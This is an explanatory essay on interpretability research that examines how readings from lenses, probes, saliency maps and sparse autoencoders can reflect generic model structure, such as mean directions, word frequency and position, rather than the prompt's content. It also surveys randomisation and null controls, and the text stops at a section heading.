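# Separating prompt-specific content from generic model structure in interpretability findings

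## How generic structure can pass for a reading of the prompt

Interpretability research studies what happens inside neural networks. A language model splits a prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token at each layer. Much of the research on language models consists of turning these activations into readings that a person can understand, such as a list of words, a label, or sometimes a sentence. Researchers tend to treat a reading as a fact about the particular prompt, roughly what the model is "thinking" at that point in the text.

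Often, part of a reading depends on what the prompt says, and this part is prompt-specific content. Generic structure is whatever stays the same across prompts, or arises without the content that the reading is supposed to report. Activations have large components that hardly vary from one prompt to the next, and the interpretability methods introduce regularities of their own, so a reading can look sensible but depend little on the prompt.

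The LessWrong post *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* contains a clear case. It tests the Jacobian lens (J-lens) on GPT-2, a small, old OpenAI model. A lens is a method that turns an activation from the middle of a model into a ranked list of vocabulary tokens, and the task was to put the model's own next token near the top of the list. The J-lens lost to an older lens at all 11 layers. After the author kept only the largest 1% of the numbers in the J-lens's matrix, it won at 7 of the 11. But across 60 different prompts, the trimmed version ranked only nine different tokens first, all of them filler such as commas and spaces. Filler is common in text, so a method that ranks it high for every prompt gets a decent score without extracting anything.

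This is weak evidence against the J-lens itself. The post's author is a self-described beginner who tried two small models, and *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports an independent replication of the method's core claims on a much larger one, Qwen 3.6 27B. But the post does show that a lens can score fairly well with a list that barely changes with the prompt.

Within one model, the same lens can also give a generic reading at one layer and a prompt-specific reading at another. *MicroLens* (2026) applied the J-lens to prompts that ask for the opposite of a word. At layer 12, the lens listed formatting tokens for both *undue* and *rural*. At layer 18, it listed *undue*, *carelessness* and *unduly* for *undue*, and *countryside*, *rural* and *farmland* for *rural*. Exchanging *undue* for *rural* inside the network changed the answer to *urban* at layers 18 to 20 but had no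 effect at layer 12, which is consistent with the lists.

### The methods in brief

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, keeps a running vector for each input token, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by the unembedding, a matrix with one row per vocabulary token. This gives each vocabulary token a score, and the highest-scoring tokens are the model's most likely next tokens.

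The logit lens performs that last step early. It takes the residual stream $h_\ell$ at some middle layer $\ell$ and treats it as if it were the final one:

$$\text{scores}_\ell = W_U \,\mathrm{LN}(h_\ell)$$

Here $\mathrm{LN}$ is the model's final normalisation, which brings the vector to a standard scale, and $W_U$ is the unembedding. An article on the Hugging Face site, *J-Space*, shows the output for the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has" in Google's Gemma 3 4B. In the lower layers shown, the output includes "been", "not" and "a", and "spider" appears only in later layers. The early tokens can all follow "has", but they would fit almost any sentence that had reached that word. The J-lens adds one more matrix to this formula, the average effect of a small change at layer $\ell$ on the final layer.

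A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict some property, such as whether a statement is true, from activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers then try to label these directions. The other two methods intervene on the model. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations to see how the model's behaviour changes. Ablation removes or overwrites a component and measures what the model loses.

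### Splitting an activation into averages

There is a simple way to see how much of an activation could possibly be about the prompt. Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, ran many text sequences through a model and split every activation into four parts. Write $h_{c,t}$ for the activation of sequence $c$ at position $t$, with $C$ sequences of $T$ tokens each. Then

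$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \mathrm{pos}_t + \mathrm{ctx}_c + \mathrm{resid}_{c,t}$$

$$\mu = \frac{1}{CT}\sum_{c,t} h_{c,t}, \qquad \mathrm{pos}_t = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c} h_{c,t} - \mu, \qquad \mathrm{ctx}_c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} h_{c,t} - \mu$$

The global mean $\mu$ is the same everywhere. The position part $\mathrm{pos}_t$ is how the token at a given position, such as the fifth, differs from the average token, regardless of the text. The context part $\mathrm{ctx}_c$ is how one sequence differs from the average sequence, and in practice it clusters by document topic. The remainder is what is left after subtracting these three parts. By construction, $\mu$ and $\mathrm{pos}_t$ are the same for every prompt in the sample, so only the context part and the remainder can contain anything specific to one prompt.

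A made-up example shows what this does to a lens. Suppose activations have just two numbers, prompt A is about France and prompt B about Japan:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | (17, 3) | (7, 3) |
| Prompt B | (15, 1) | (9, 1) |

The mean of all four cells is $\mu = (12, 2)$. Position 1 averages (16, 2), so its position part is (4, 0), and position 2's is (−4, 0). Prompt A averages (12, 3), so its context part is (0, 1), and prompt B's is (0, −1). The remainder is (1, 0) for A at position 1 and B at position 2, and (−1, 0) for the other two cells.

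The model now has three vocabulary tokens, with unembedding rows (1, 0) for "the", (0, 2) for "Paris" and (0, −2) for "Tokyo", and we ignore the normalisation. "The" scores highest in all four cells. "Paris" comes second in all four, including the two from the prompt about Japan, where it scores 2 against −2 for "Tokyo". Anyone who looked only at prompt A would think the lens had picked up France. Subtracting $\mu$ makes the top token at position 2 "Paris" for A and "Tokyo" for B, but the top token at position 1 is still "the" for both. Subtracting the position part as well makes the right city the top token in all four cells.

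In this example, the global mean accounts for 89% of the total squared length of the activations. Position also accounts for 89% of the variance around that mean, while the context part and the remainder each account for under 6%.

Song and Zhong measured real models with a "relative norm", which differs slightly from the variance share used above. It is the strength of the strongest single direction in the position parts, divided by that of the strongest single direction in the mean-centred activations. In the toy example the relative norm is 0.97 and the true variance share is 0.89, so the figures indicate only rough size. On a corpus of web text, the relative norm averaged over layers was 0.84 for GPT-2, 0.78 for BERT, 0.30 for BLOOM and 0.14 for Llama 2. It can vary widely between layers, and in GPT-2 it stays above 0.97 up to layer 8 and then falls to 0.075 at the last layer. GPT-2 and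 BERT add a position vector to each token at the input, while BLOOM and Llama 2 handle position inside attention (the step in which a token draws on earlier ones), which may explain much of the gap between the two pairs.

The remainder deserves some caution too. Song and Zhong call it "not negligible" and note that it holds token-specific information. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) measured shares of variance in a setting where the task behind each sequence was known, and found that the task and the current token together explain most of the variance once the context is long. So readings of two prompts can differ merely because the prompts have different words at the position being read, which makes the difference prompt-specific only in a limited sense.

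### Where the constant signal comes from

Word frequency is the most mundane source of this confusion. Without information about a text, a model predicts best by favoring common words, and training builds this default into the weights. The GPT-2 post found that the fixed bias that enters every score at the final step, for both lenses, has a correlation of 0.656 with the logarithm of token frequency. Subtracting this bias moved the correct token from rank 43 to rank 910 in the logit lens at the earliest layer, so most of the apparently good early rank came from word frequency.

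The rows of the unembedding also share structure. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports an average cosine similarity of 0.518 between a token's row and the mean of all rows (1 would mean all rows point the same way). This shared part does not change a ranking by itself, because it adds the same amount to every token's score. It can change the ranking if the rows are rescaled to equal length, and the paper subtracts the mean row before rescaling.

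Some of the frequency guess comes from a few coordinates. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) studies outlier dimensions in the last layer, defined as coordinates whose typical size, across 50,000 text fragments, falls in the top 1% of all values in that layer. Pythia-12B has 36 of them out of 5,120. When the researchers set all the other coordinates to zero, the model's accuracy at predicting the next word fell from 43.0% to 4.7%, and it produced only 195 different tokens over the whole dataset, including "the" more than 15,000 times. When they kept 36 random coordinates instead, the model produced over 7,000 different tokens and was almost never right. Removing only the outlier dimensions lowered accuracy to 34.3% and made the predictions more varied. The pattern held in five of the eight models. In OPT-13B, one of the exceptions, removing the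 outlier dimensions made almost no difference.

Massive activations are different from outlier dimensions, although people often confuse the two. An outlier dimension is large for most inputs and tokens. A massive activation is a single number, at one coordinate and one token position, that exceeds 100 and is at least about a thousand times the median. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found at most four at a time in LLaMA2-7B, always in coordinates 1415 and 2533, and only on the first token and the first full stop or line break. The largest averaged 2,557 over 100 sequences, with a standard deviation of 141. Setting the four numbers to zero raised the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 5.47 to infinity. Setting them to their average values left perplexity at 5.47, which suggests that the model needs these numbers even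 though they carry no information about the text.

Massive activations affect whole vectors. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traced them in Qwen3-4B to one early layer, after which the first token's vector points in nearly the same direction for every input tested. Qwen3-4B has no special start token, so the first token is an ordinary word that varies by prompt, and the model largely overwrites it. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) found that normalisation then turns tokens with massive activations into sparse, near-constant inputs for the next computation. A lens applied to a prompt's first token will therefore mostly reflect the model's generic structure rather than the prompt's content.

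The rest of the generic structure comes from position. Song and Zhong found that the position parts trace a smooth, low-dimensional curve, and that in BLOOM the curve keeps its shape even when the input is a string of random tokens. Dong, Li and colleagues applied a similar decomposition to variants of TinyLlama in *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (2024), and deleted parts of the first four tokens' vectors inside the attention step. In a variant without built-in position signals, deleting the part shared across texts raised perplexity from 7.56 to over 1,000, while deleting everything specific to the text raised it only to 8.20.

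A constant component distorts some methods more than others. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) points out that massive activations can dominate a vector's length but add little variance, because they hardly change. A linear probe with an intercept can absorb a constant offset completely, but a lens scores the whole vector, including the offset. Cosine similarity between activations has the same problem.

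Subtracting the mean is the obvious remedy, but it doesn't always help. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) compared the arrangement of 169 demographic groups in a model's activations with survey data. The activations pointed almost entirely in one shared direction, and removing it raised the overall correlation with the surveys from 0.185 to 0.301. But the relevant comparison was within each type of group, and there the correlation fell for all three types that the paper checked, in one case from 0.455 to 0.375, because the shared direction held some of the signal.

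### Four meanings of "generic"

Critics who call a finding generic may mean any of four things. Each needs its own null control, which means rerunning the analysis after removing or randomising what it supposedly reads.

| Sense of "generic" | Null control | The finding fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Constant across inputs | Swap in an unrelated prompt | both prompts give the same reading |
| Produced by a corpus average | Put the average over many texts in place of what this prompt contributes | the result survives the replacement |
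| Present even with random weights | Repeat the analysis on an untrained copy of the same architecture | the untrained copy gives a similar result |
| Produced by any perturbation of the same size | Push along a random direction of equal length (a norm-matched random direction) | the random push has a similar effect |

A finding can fail one of these tests and pass the others. The best example is in *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (Tuomi, 2026), which examines the global mean direction of the residual stream in Phi-2, a small Microsoft model. This direction makes up 0.33 to 0.44 of the stream's length through most of the network. It is useless as a reading of the prompt because it is by definition a corpus average, and it is almost identical for two different samples of prose (cosine similarity 0.97 to 0.98).

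Removing the mean direction from the stream at layer 10 multiplied the share of strongly firing internal units by about nine. Across the three layers tested, the effect was 23 to 59 times that of a norm-matched random direction, so the size of the perturbation alone does not explain it. An untrained copy of Phi-2 also has a mean direction, and a relatively larger one, at 0.54 to 0.78 of the stream, but removing it left the units' firing roughly unchanged. A mean direction is therefore generic in the sense that it exists without training, but its effect on the units' firing depends on training.

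Tuomi's figures also show that whether something counts as constant depends on which texts are compared. The similarity of the mean direction drops to between 0.76 and 0.84 between prose and computer code, and it is close to zero between prose and a single repeated token. Swapping prompts within one kind of text can therefore make something look constant when a wider swap would change it.

Massive activations fail the prompt swap almost completely. However, they pass the comparison with an equal-sized intervention, because performance did not drop when Sun and colleagues zeroed the same number of ordinary activations instead. The architecture alone does not produce them either. Models that Sun and colleagues trained with explicit bias terms never developed them, and *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) tracks how they appear and grow during training.

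A model can process text in the corpus-average way and still produce outputs that vary with the prompt. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) replaced the attention pattern of every head (each of the parallel units that move information between tokens) with its average over a corpus. Early in the training of three Pythia models, of up to 12 billion parameters, this left the error on real text unchanged. The models' predictions at that stage depend on the words in the prompt, but the models combine those words in the average way until around the point in training when they learn to continue patterns from earlier in the prompt.

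The J-lens also mixes the two senses. Its matrix is an average that stays the same for every prompt, so a direction derived from it reflects what *U-Space* (2026) calls the model's "general disposition to verbalize" a word. The matrix multiplies a vector that comes from the prompt, which is how *undue* and *rural* could get such different lists at layer 18. But the average matrix cannot capture a word's unusual role in a particular sentence.

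Some papers now build this separation into their design. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) tests its probes against shuffled labels, a matrix of random numbers with the same shape as the activations, and a probe given only which tokens the prompt contains. Each control addresses a single rival explanation. The last one covers a concern outside the four senses, since a reading can change with every prompt and still add nothing beyond the text itself.

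The individual words in a reading can also result from chance features of one network. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) subtracts the logit-lens scores of one prompt from those of a contrasting prompt, which cancels whatever the two have in common. In a test on five copies of Pythia-410M that differed only in their random starting weights, the top ten tokens barely overlapped between copies (0.08 on a scale where 1 means identical lists), yet the scores separated the two concepts in the right direction in all five. The contrast between the prompts was real in each network, but a researcher who relied on the exact words would have interpreted each copy differently.

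## The view that many readings survive when their supposed object is removed

If a researcher scrambles a network's weights, or replaces the learned parts of a method with random numbers, and the readings look about as good as before, they can't be evidence for whatever the researcher removed. Sceptics about interpretability argue that this has happened to many influential methods, from saliency maps to sparse autoencoders. They think the usual evidence for a reading would look much the same if the model hadn't learned what the reading describes, though they mostly don't deny that models represent things.

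### Saliency maps and edge detectors

The argument began with image classifiers. A saliency map highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most when a network classified an image. By 2018 there were many methods for computing these maps, and researchers often judged a method by whether its maps looked sensible. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests that don't rely on that judgment.

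The weight-randomisation test replaces learned weights with random ones and recomputes the map. It randomises either one layer after another from the output down, until no learned weights remain, or a single layer while the others keep their learned weights. The label-randomisation test trains a second copy of the network on the same images with shuffled labels. That copy can memorise its training images, and the researchers trained it to over 95% accuracy on them, but it does no better than chance on new images. A map that explains what the network learned should change a lot in both tests. For example, if a map of a CT scan stays the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map doesn't explain anything about the diagnoses.

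| Method | How it builds the map | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Measures how much the class score changes with each pixel | Passes |
| GradCAM | Weights the last convolutional layer's feature maps by their average gradient | Passes |
| Guided Backpropagation | Computes the gradient but discards negative values on the way back | Fails, with no visible effect of random weights |
| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies the GradCAM and Guided Backpropagation maps | Fails in the same way |
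| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | Multiply the image by a gradient, or by an average of gradients | Mixed |

The result is mixed because the map is the gradient multiplied by the image, so the image's outline survives even when the gradient is noise. In the map for a photograph of a junco, the bird remained recognisable after several of the network's 17 blocks had been randomised. The signs of the map's values changed, and their rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost at once. But the rank correlation of the absolute values stayed high, and a person looking at the map mostly sees those.

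Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a classical image filter that involves no network and no training data. The edge detector's pictures looked strikingly similar to those from Guided Backpropagation. A very small network shows how this can happen. It slides one 3×3 filter $w$ over the image $x$, sets negative results to zero, and adds up the rest to get its output $f$. Away from the border, the gradient at pixel $(i,j)$ is

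$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\, w_{km}$$

where $a$ is 1 wherever the filter's result was positive and 0 elsewhere. In a uniform patch of the image, all the $a$'s are equal and every pixel gets the same gradient. Near an edge the pattern of ones and zeros changes, and the gradient changes with it. None of this requires a trained filter, so a random one will draw edges too.

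*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder and colleagues, 2022) criticizes the version of the test that starts at the output layer and works down. One problem with this design is that while only the top layers are random, the lower layers still respond to the same shapes and textures, so even a faithful map should keep some of its form. The test is also easy to pass, since a method that turned the weights into meaningless noise would give a new map whenever the weights changed. The test can therefore rule out a method for a given purpose, but it is a poor way to rank the methods that pass. Adebayo and colleagues concede that a map that ignores the weights may still reflect the architecture, which could be useful to someone studying the architecture.

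### The dead salmon

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to the methods people now use on language models. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found parts of the salmon's brain that predicted the emotional content. A scan divides the brain into many small volumes, and if you test each one without correcting for the number of tests, some will match the photographs by chance.

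Méloux and colleagues ran their own version of the dead salmon experiment on BERT, an early language model from Google, with all its weights randomized. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged the activations over each sentence. Several of the main directions of variation in these averages correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe predicted the sentiment better than chance.

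The analogy is a little misleading. Nothing about human emotions had reached the salmon's brain, whereas the words of a film review do express sentiment, and a random network preserves some information about which words it received. The probe may well have detected something true about the text, but it would be a mistake to conclude that BERT had learned it.

Their proposed remedy is to run the same method on many randomised copies of the network and count how often it does as well. If $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the explanation's score on the trained network and $T_b$ its score on the $b$-th of $B$ random copies, the p-value is

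$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

If 3 of 100 random copies match or beat the trained network's score, $\hat p$ is 4/101, or about 0.04. The score can be any measure of how well an explanation fits, such as a probe's accuracy.

Méloux and colleagues tried this with 100 random copies on three probing tasks, and the results varied widely. For sentiment, probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. For parts of speech (noun, verb and so on), only the middle layers beat the random copies. The test measures only what the trained layers add, and they point out that the other layers still contain the information, since much of it is already present in the token embeddings, the vectors that represent the input words.

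The last task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's representations of their names. The random copies kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location, and random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the end of the network the difference was around 25 standard deviations. For sentiment, the control test found no difference, which doesn't rule one out, and later layers did show a rising trend. The control narrowed the finding about parts of speech and left a modest but very secure finding about geography.

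Méloux and colleagues call this sort of control "a very low bar". They think the deeper problem is that several incompatible explanations can fit the same evidence, and they give a tiny example. A model copies its input, 0 or 1, into two internal units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. A researcher who disables B sees no change in behaviour and may report A as the mechanism. A colleague who disables A could report B with equal justification. They would have to force each unit to 1 while the input is 0 to discover that both units matter. Comparing the model with random copies doesn't help here, because the model really does compute its output and the evidence still fails to single out how. (Researchers have also found plausible circuits, meaning small subnetworks that supposedly implement a behaviour, in random networks.)

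Méloux and colleagues argue that the field might as well adopt statistical remedies systematically, since many of the fixes so far, such as random baselines and limits on a probe's capacity, are already statistical. They are responding to the objection that these are early problems that better methods will fix one at a time. Their argument seems right to me about testing, but it doesn't settle how many existing findings would fail.

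### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

An SAE has tens of thousands of dictionary entries, called latents, which is far too many to label by hand, so researchers use a language model to label them. Usually, they give the model passages where a latent is active, and it writes a short explanation. They then give it that explanation and a set of passages with some tokens marked, and it has to pick out the passages where the marks match the latent's activity. If it does well, the latent gets a high "auto-interpretability" score.

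Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the weight-randomisation test to this procedure. They trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and then on randomised versions of the same models. One version replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. Another kept the trained embeddings and randomised everything else, and a third used Pythia's weights from before training. As a negative control, they fed the trained model fresh noise in place of the embedding each time a token appeared.

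In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. The gap between the trained and randomised versions was wider in small models. On other common measures of SAE quality, such as how well the SAE reconstructs the activations, the randomised versions were also closer to the trained model than to the noise control.

The noise control suggests that the random models score well because random weights still turn the same token into a consistent vector, and a latent that fires on one word is easy to explain. Heap and colleagues checked this by measuring how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. Latents in the random models tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, but in the trained model the spread grew in later layers, as expected if latents there respond to something more abstract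 than a word.

They also offer a mathematical reason why random layers might not get in an SAE's way. Suppose the input is a sum of a few directions from a large set, $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions, most entries of $z$ are zero, and $\varepsilon$ is a little noise. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon$$

which is again a sum of a few directions, with the same $z$. The sparse structure that an SAE looks for can therefore pass through a layer that has learned nothing. Small experiments suggested that random networks with nonlinear layers may even make their inputs sparser, but Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

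The paper's original title was *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The current title attributes the result to the metrics, which fits the evidence better. Heap and colleagues explicitly don't claim that SAEs find nothing extra in trained models, and their measure of token spread did distinguish trained models from random ones. They tested only the Pythia family.

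### Random dictionaries on a trained model

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE instead of the model. They began with artificial data whose true features they knew. These features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and each activation was a sum of about 20 of them with varying strengths. They then trained four kinds of SAE on the data, each with exactly 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time.

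When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four kinds of sparse autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance in the data. Three of them (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, almost all of them among the most common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, the same three explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, while TopK found 99.9% of them. TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to find the features. The other three had learned different directions that reconstructed the data fairly well.

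Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so there Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with deliberately handicapped ones. An SAE has an encoder, which computes how active each latent is, and a decoder, which gives each latent a direction and adds up the active ones. They built three baselines:

- In the Frozen Decoder, each latent has a random direction that never changes, and training adjusts only the encoder and the biases.
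- In the Soft-Frozen Decoder, the directions start out random and can move, but the researchers pull back any direction whose cosine similarity with its starting point falls below 0.8.
- In the Frozen Encoder, random weights fix which contexts tend to activate each latent, and training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

All the SAEs trained on the same 500 million tokens of web text. The main results come from layer 12 of Google's Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents per SAE. In the paper's headline comparison, the fully trained SAE scored 0.90 for interpretability, 0.72 for probing and 0.72 for editing, while the baselines scored 0.87, 0.69 and 0.73. The interpretability score measures how accurately a language model predicts whether a passage activates a latent, given the latent's description. Probing tests how well the single best latent identifies a concept, such as the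 sentiment of a review. Guessing would score 0.5 for both interpretability and probing.

The editing test uses the RAVEL benchmark. The researchers transfer some latent values from one word to another, say from "Tokyo" to "Paris", and check whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. The score averages success at changing the target fact and success at preserving the others.

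However, the headline figures come from different baselines, and no baseline does well on everything. These are the averages over three runs for BatchTopK with about 160 active latents:

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

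The editing result comes from the Soft-Frozen Decoder and the probing result from the Frozen Decoder. The Soft-Frozen Decoder also comes close on interpretability, but only about 30% of the Frozen Encoder's latents score above 0.7. Even the Frozen Decoder's directions contain some information about the model, because in this version Korznikov and colleagues drew them from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations.

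The paper's word for these results, "match", is somewhat generous. Across three model layers and two kinds of SAE, the fully trained version explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better in 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. The editing scores also have a high floor, presumably because an edit that does nothing still earns about half marks for leaving the other facts alone. In Llama 3 8B, one Frozen Decoder explained none of the variance and scored exactly 0.500 on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, against 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. At layer 19 of Gemma, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.52, so their close agreement is not very informative. Layer 12 is a better test, and there the Soft-Frozen Decoder does score about as well as the fully trained SAE.

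But the Soft-Frozen Decoder still learns, because its encoder trains freely and its decoder directions can move further than the name suggests. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that point, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any latent can align closely with a given feature is below $10^{-315}$. This rules out close alignment with an arbitrary feature, but not substantial partial alignment.

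Two of their other results are better answers. Tightening the limit from 0.8 to 0.95 lowers the maximum possible change from 0.6 to about 0.31, yet editing fell only from 0.728 to 0.681 and probing from 0.659 to 0.637. An ordinary JumpReLU SAE also reached 0.80 of its eventual 0.86 in explained variance after 5% of its training, when most of its directions had barely changed. Ordinary SAEs may therefore get much of their performance as the Soft-Frozen Decoder does, by slightly adjusting random starting directions.

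A more basic reply is that all three baselines use activations from a fully trained Gemma. If a random latent can help identify the sentiment of a review, the activations must contain information about sentiment. Korznikov and colleagues themselves suggest that with tens of thousands of latents, some will track any given concept by chance, and the probing test picks out the best one. Their result undermines the claim that the model itself uses a particular latent as a unit, but it doesn't show that the activations lack content. The authors describe it as a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs.

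The baselines' readings also depend on the prompt. One of the handicapped SAEs had a latent that responded to words for kindness and positive traits, so it is active on some texts and not others. It would pass a prompt-swap test even though its direction is close to random.

### Patterns that depend on the dataset

People also sometimes see patterns that aren't there, as Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) concluded in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They showed annotators the sentences that most strongly activated a given direction in BERT and asked whether the sentences had a pattern in common. The annotators often disagreed, and some found patterns considerably more readily than others.

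Even a real pattern is limited evidence about the model. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that a network does not necessarily use a feature that people can describe well.

A direction that consistently seemed to stand for one thing in one dataset could also seem to stand for something else in another. This is the illusion in the paper's title. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute it partly to the peculiarities of common datasets and partly to the geometry of BERT's activations. They also report evidence that some directions keep their meaning across datasets, so they don't conclude that every such reading is an illusion.

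### Controls that come out empty

Some methods find almost nothing in a random network. Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, use only the sign of each coordinate in the residual stream. For a concept such as animals or emotions, they take up to 50 example tokens and look for coordinates whose sign separates those tokens from the rest of the vocabulary. If $p^+$ is the share of the concept's tokens with a positive value at some coordinate, and $p^-$ the share among all other tokens, the coordinate's score is

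$$\frac{1 + |p^+ - p^-|}{2}$$

which runs from 0.5 for no separation to 1 for perfect separation. A concept counts as discoverable if a coordinate reaches 0.75.

In the trained models, this worked for all 175 concepts in Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3 4B, and for 168 of the 171 testable concepts in Mistral 7B. In untrained copies with random weights, it worked for 0 of 175 in Qwen, 0 of 175 in Gemma and 11 of 175 in Mistral. A search without predefined concepts found nothing in the first two untrained models and one group in Mistral, which included "widely", "itched", "installed" and "EqualTo". Nalagatla and colleagues used only one random copy of each model, so the lowest p-value possible under the formula from Méloux and colleagues was 0.5. However, more copies would be unlikely to close a gap as large as 175 to 0.

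This result is compatible with Heap and colleagues' result. An SAE latent can get a good score by responding to a single word, and random weights preserve the identity of words. The sign method requires many different words to share a pattern because their meanings are related, and random weights are unlikely to produce such a pattern.

The same control also ruled out a pattern that had looked promising, a banded, diamond-shaped lattice that Nalagatla and colleagues saw when they plotted every coordinate across a model's layers for twenty prompts. The lattice was the same for every prompt, and untrained language, vision and audio models produced it too, although training changed its internal banding and density. No individual coordinate followed the lattice, so they stopped studying the overall shape and began to read the coordinates one at a time.

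## The view that readings carry the prompt's content

Defenders of interpretability methods can accept most of these results, because some readings can pass a control that others fail. They base their own case on experiments that change the model's internal representations. Suppose a lens lists *spider* while a model answers a question about an unnamed animal. If that reading is right, replacing the representation of a spider with that of an ant should make the model give the answer for ants.

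Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic make the most developed case for this view in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the July 2026 paper that introduced the J-lens. Most of their experiments use Claude Sonnet 4.5, and they number layers from 0 to 100, as percentages of the model's depth. Their evidence about readings doesn't depend on the comparison to a theory of human consciousness in the paper's title.

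### How the Jacobian lens works

The J-lens adds to the logit lens an estimate of what the remaining layers would usually do to an activation. To build the estimate for layer $\ell$, Gurnee and colleagues run a 128-token passage through the model and backpropagate from the final layer, which means working backwards to find how a small change at one point would alter the result. For each position $t$, and each position $t'$ at or after it, this gives a Jacobian, a matrix of how much every coordinate of the final vector changes per unit of change in every coordinate of $h_{\ell,t}$. Later positions count because a model may store a word now and say it several tokens later. The researchers average the matrices over positions, repeat the process for 1,000 passages that resemble pretraining text, and average again:

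$$J_\ell = \underset{\text{passages},\;t,\;t'\ge t}{\text{mean}}\;\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$$

Here $h_{L,t'}$ is the final layer's vector at position $t'$. The researchers do this once per model. To read a new activation, they multiply it by $J_\ell$ and then finish as the logit lens does, with the normalisation and the unembedding:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

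The softmax turns the scores into probabilities without changing their order.

The averaging is meant to remove effects specific to individual prompts. A Jacobian from a single prompt reflects both the model's general tendency to output a word and the word's role in that prompt. For example, if a prompt asks for the opposite of *hot*, a stronger representation of *hot* might make the model more likely to output *cold*. Over many texts, such effects should mostly cancel, leaving the ordinary tendency of the *hot* representation to make the model output *hot*.

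The J-lens can give a good reading without predicting the next token well. In Sonnet 4.5, it predicted the next token less accurately than the logit lens through most of the network. The tuned lens, which uses a linear map trained to match the model's final output, did best, but in early layers its advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from a constant term that ignores the input. On a prompt where the model had to get to *red* by way of *Mars*, the tuned lens listed *red* from layer 38 onwards, while the J-lens listed *color*, then *Mars*, then *red*. Gurnee and colleagues also compared the lenses on six sets of prompts with a known intermediate step that appears in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. The J-lens ranked these steps higher than the other lenses did on all six sets, although its lead over the logit lens was modest on two.

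This makes the failed replication on GPT-2 less damaging, since ranking the model's next token is a poor test of the J-lens, but it doesn't fully explain the failure. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* reports that the lens also lost on a task that should have favoured it, and that fitting it on 150 sequences instead of 30 made almost no difference. Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know whether small models have the structure the lens is meant to find.

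### Readings that follow the prompt

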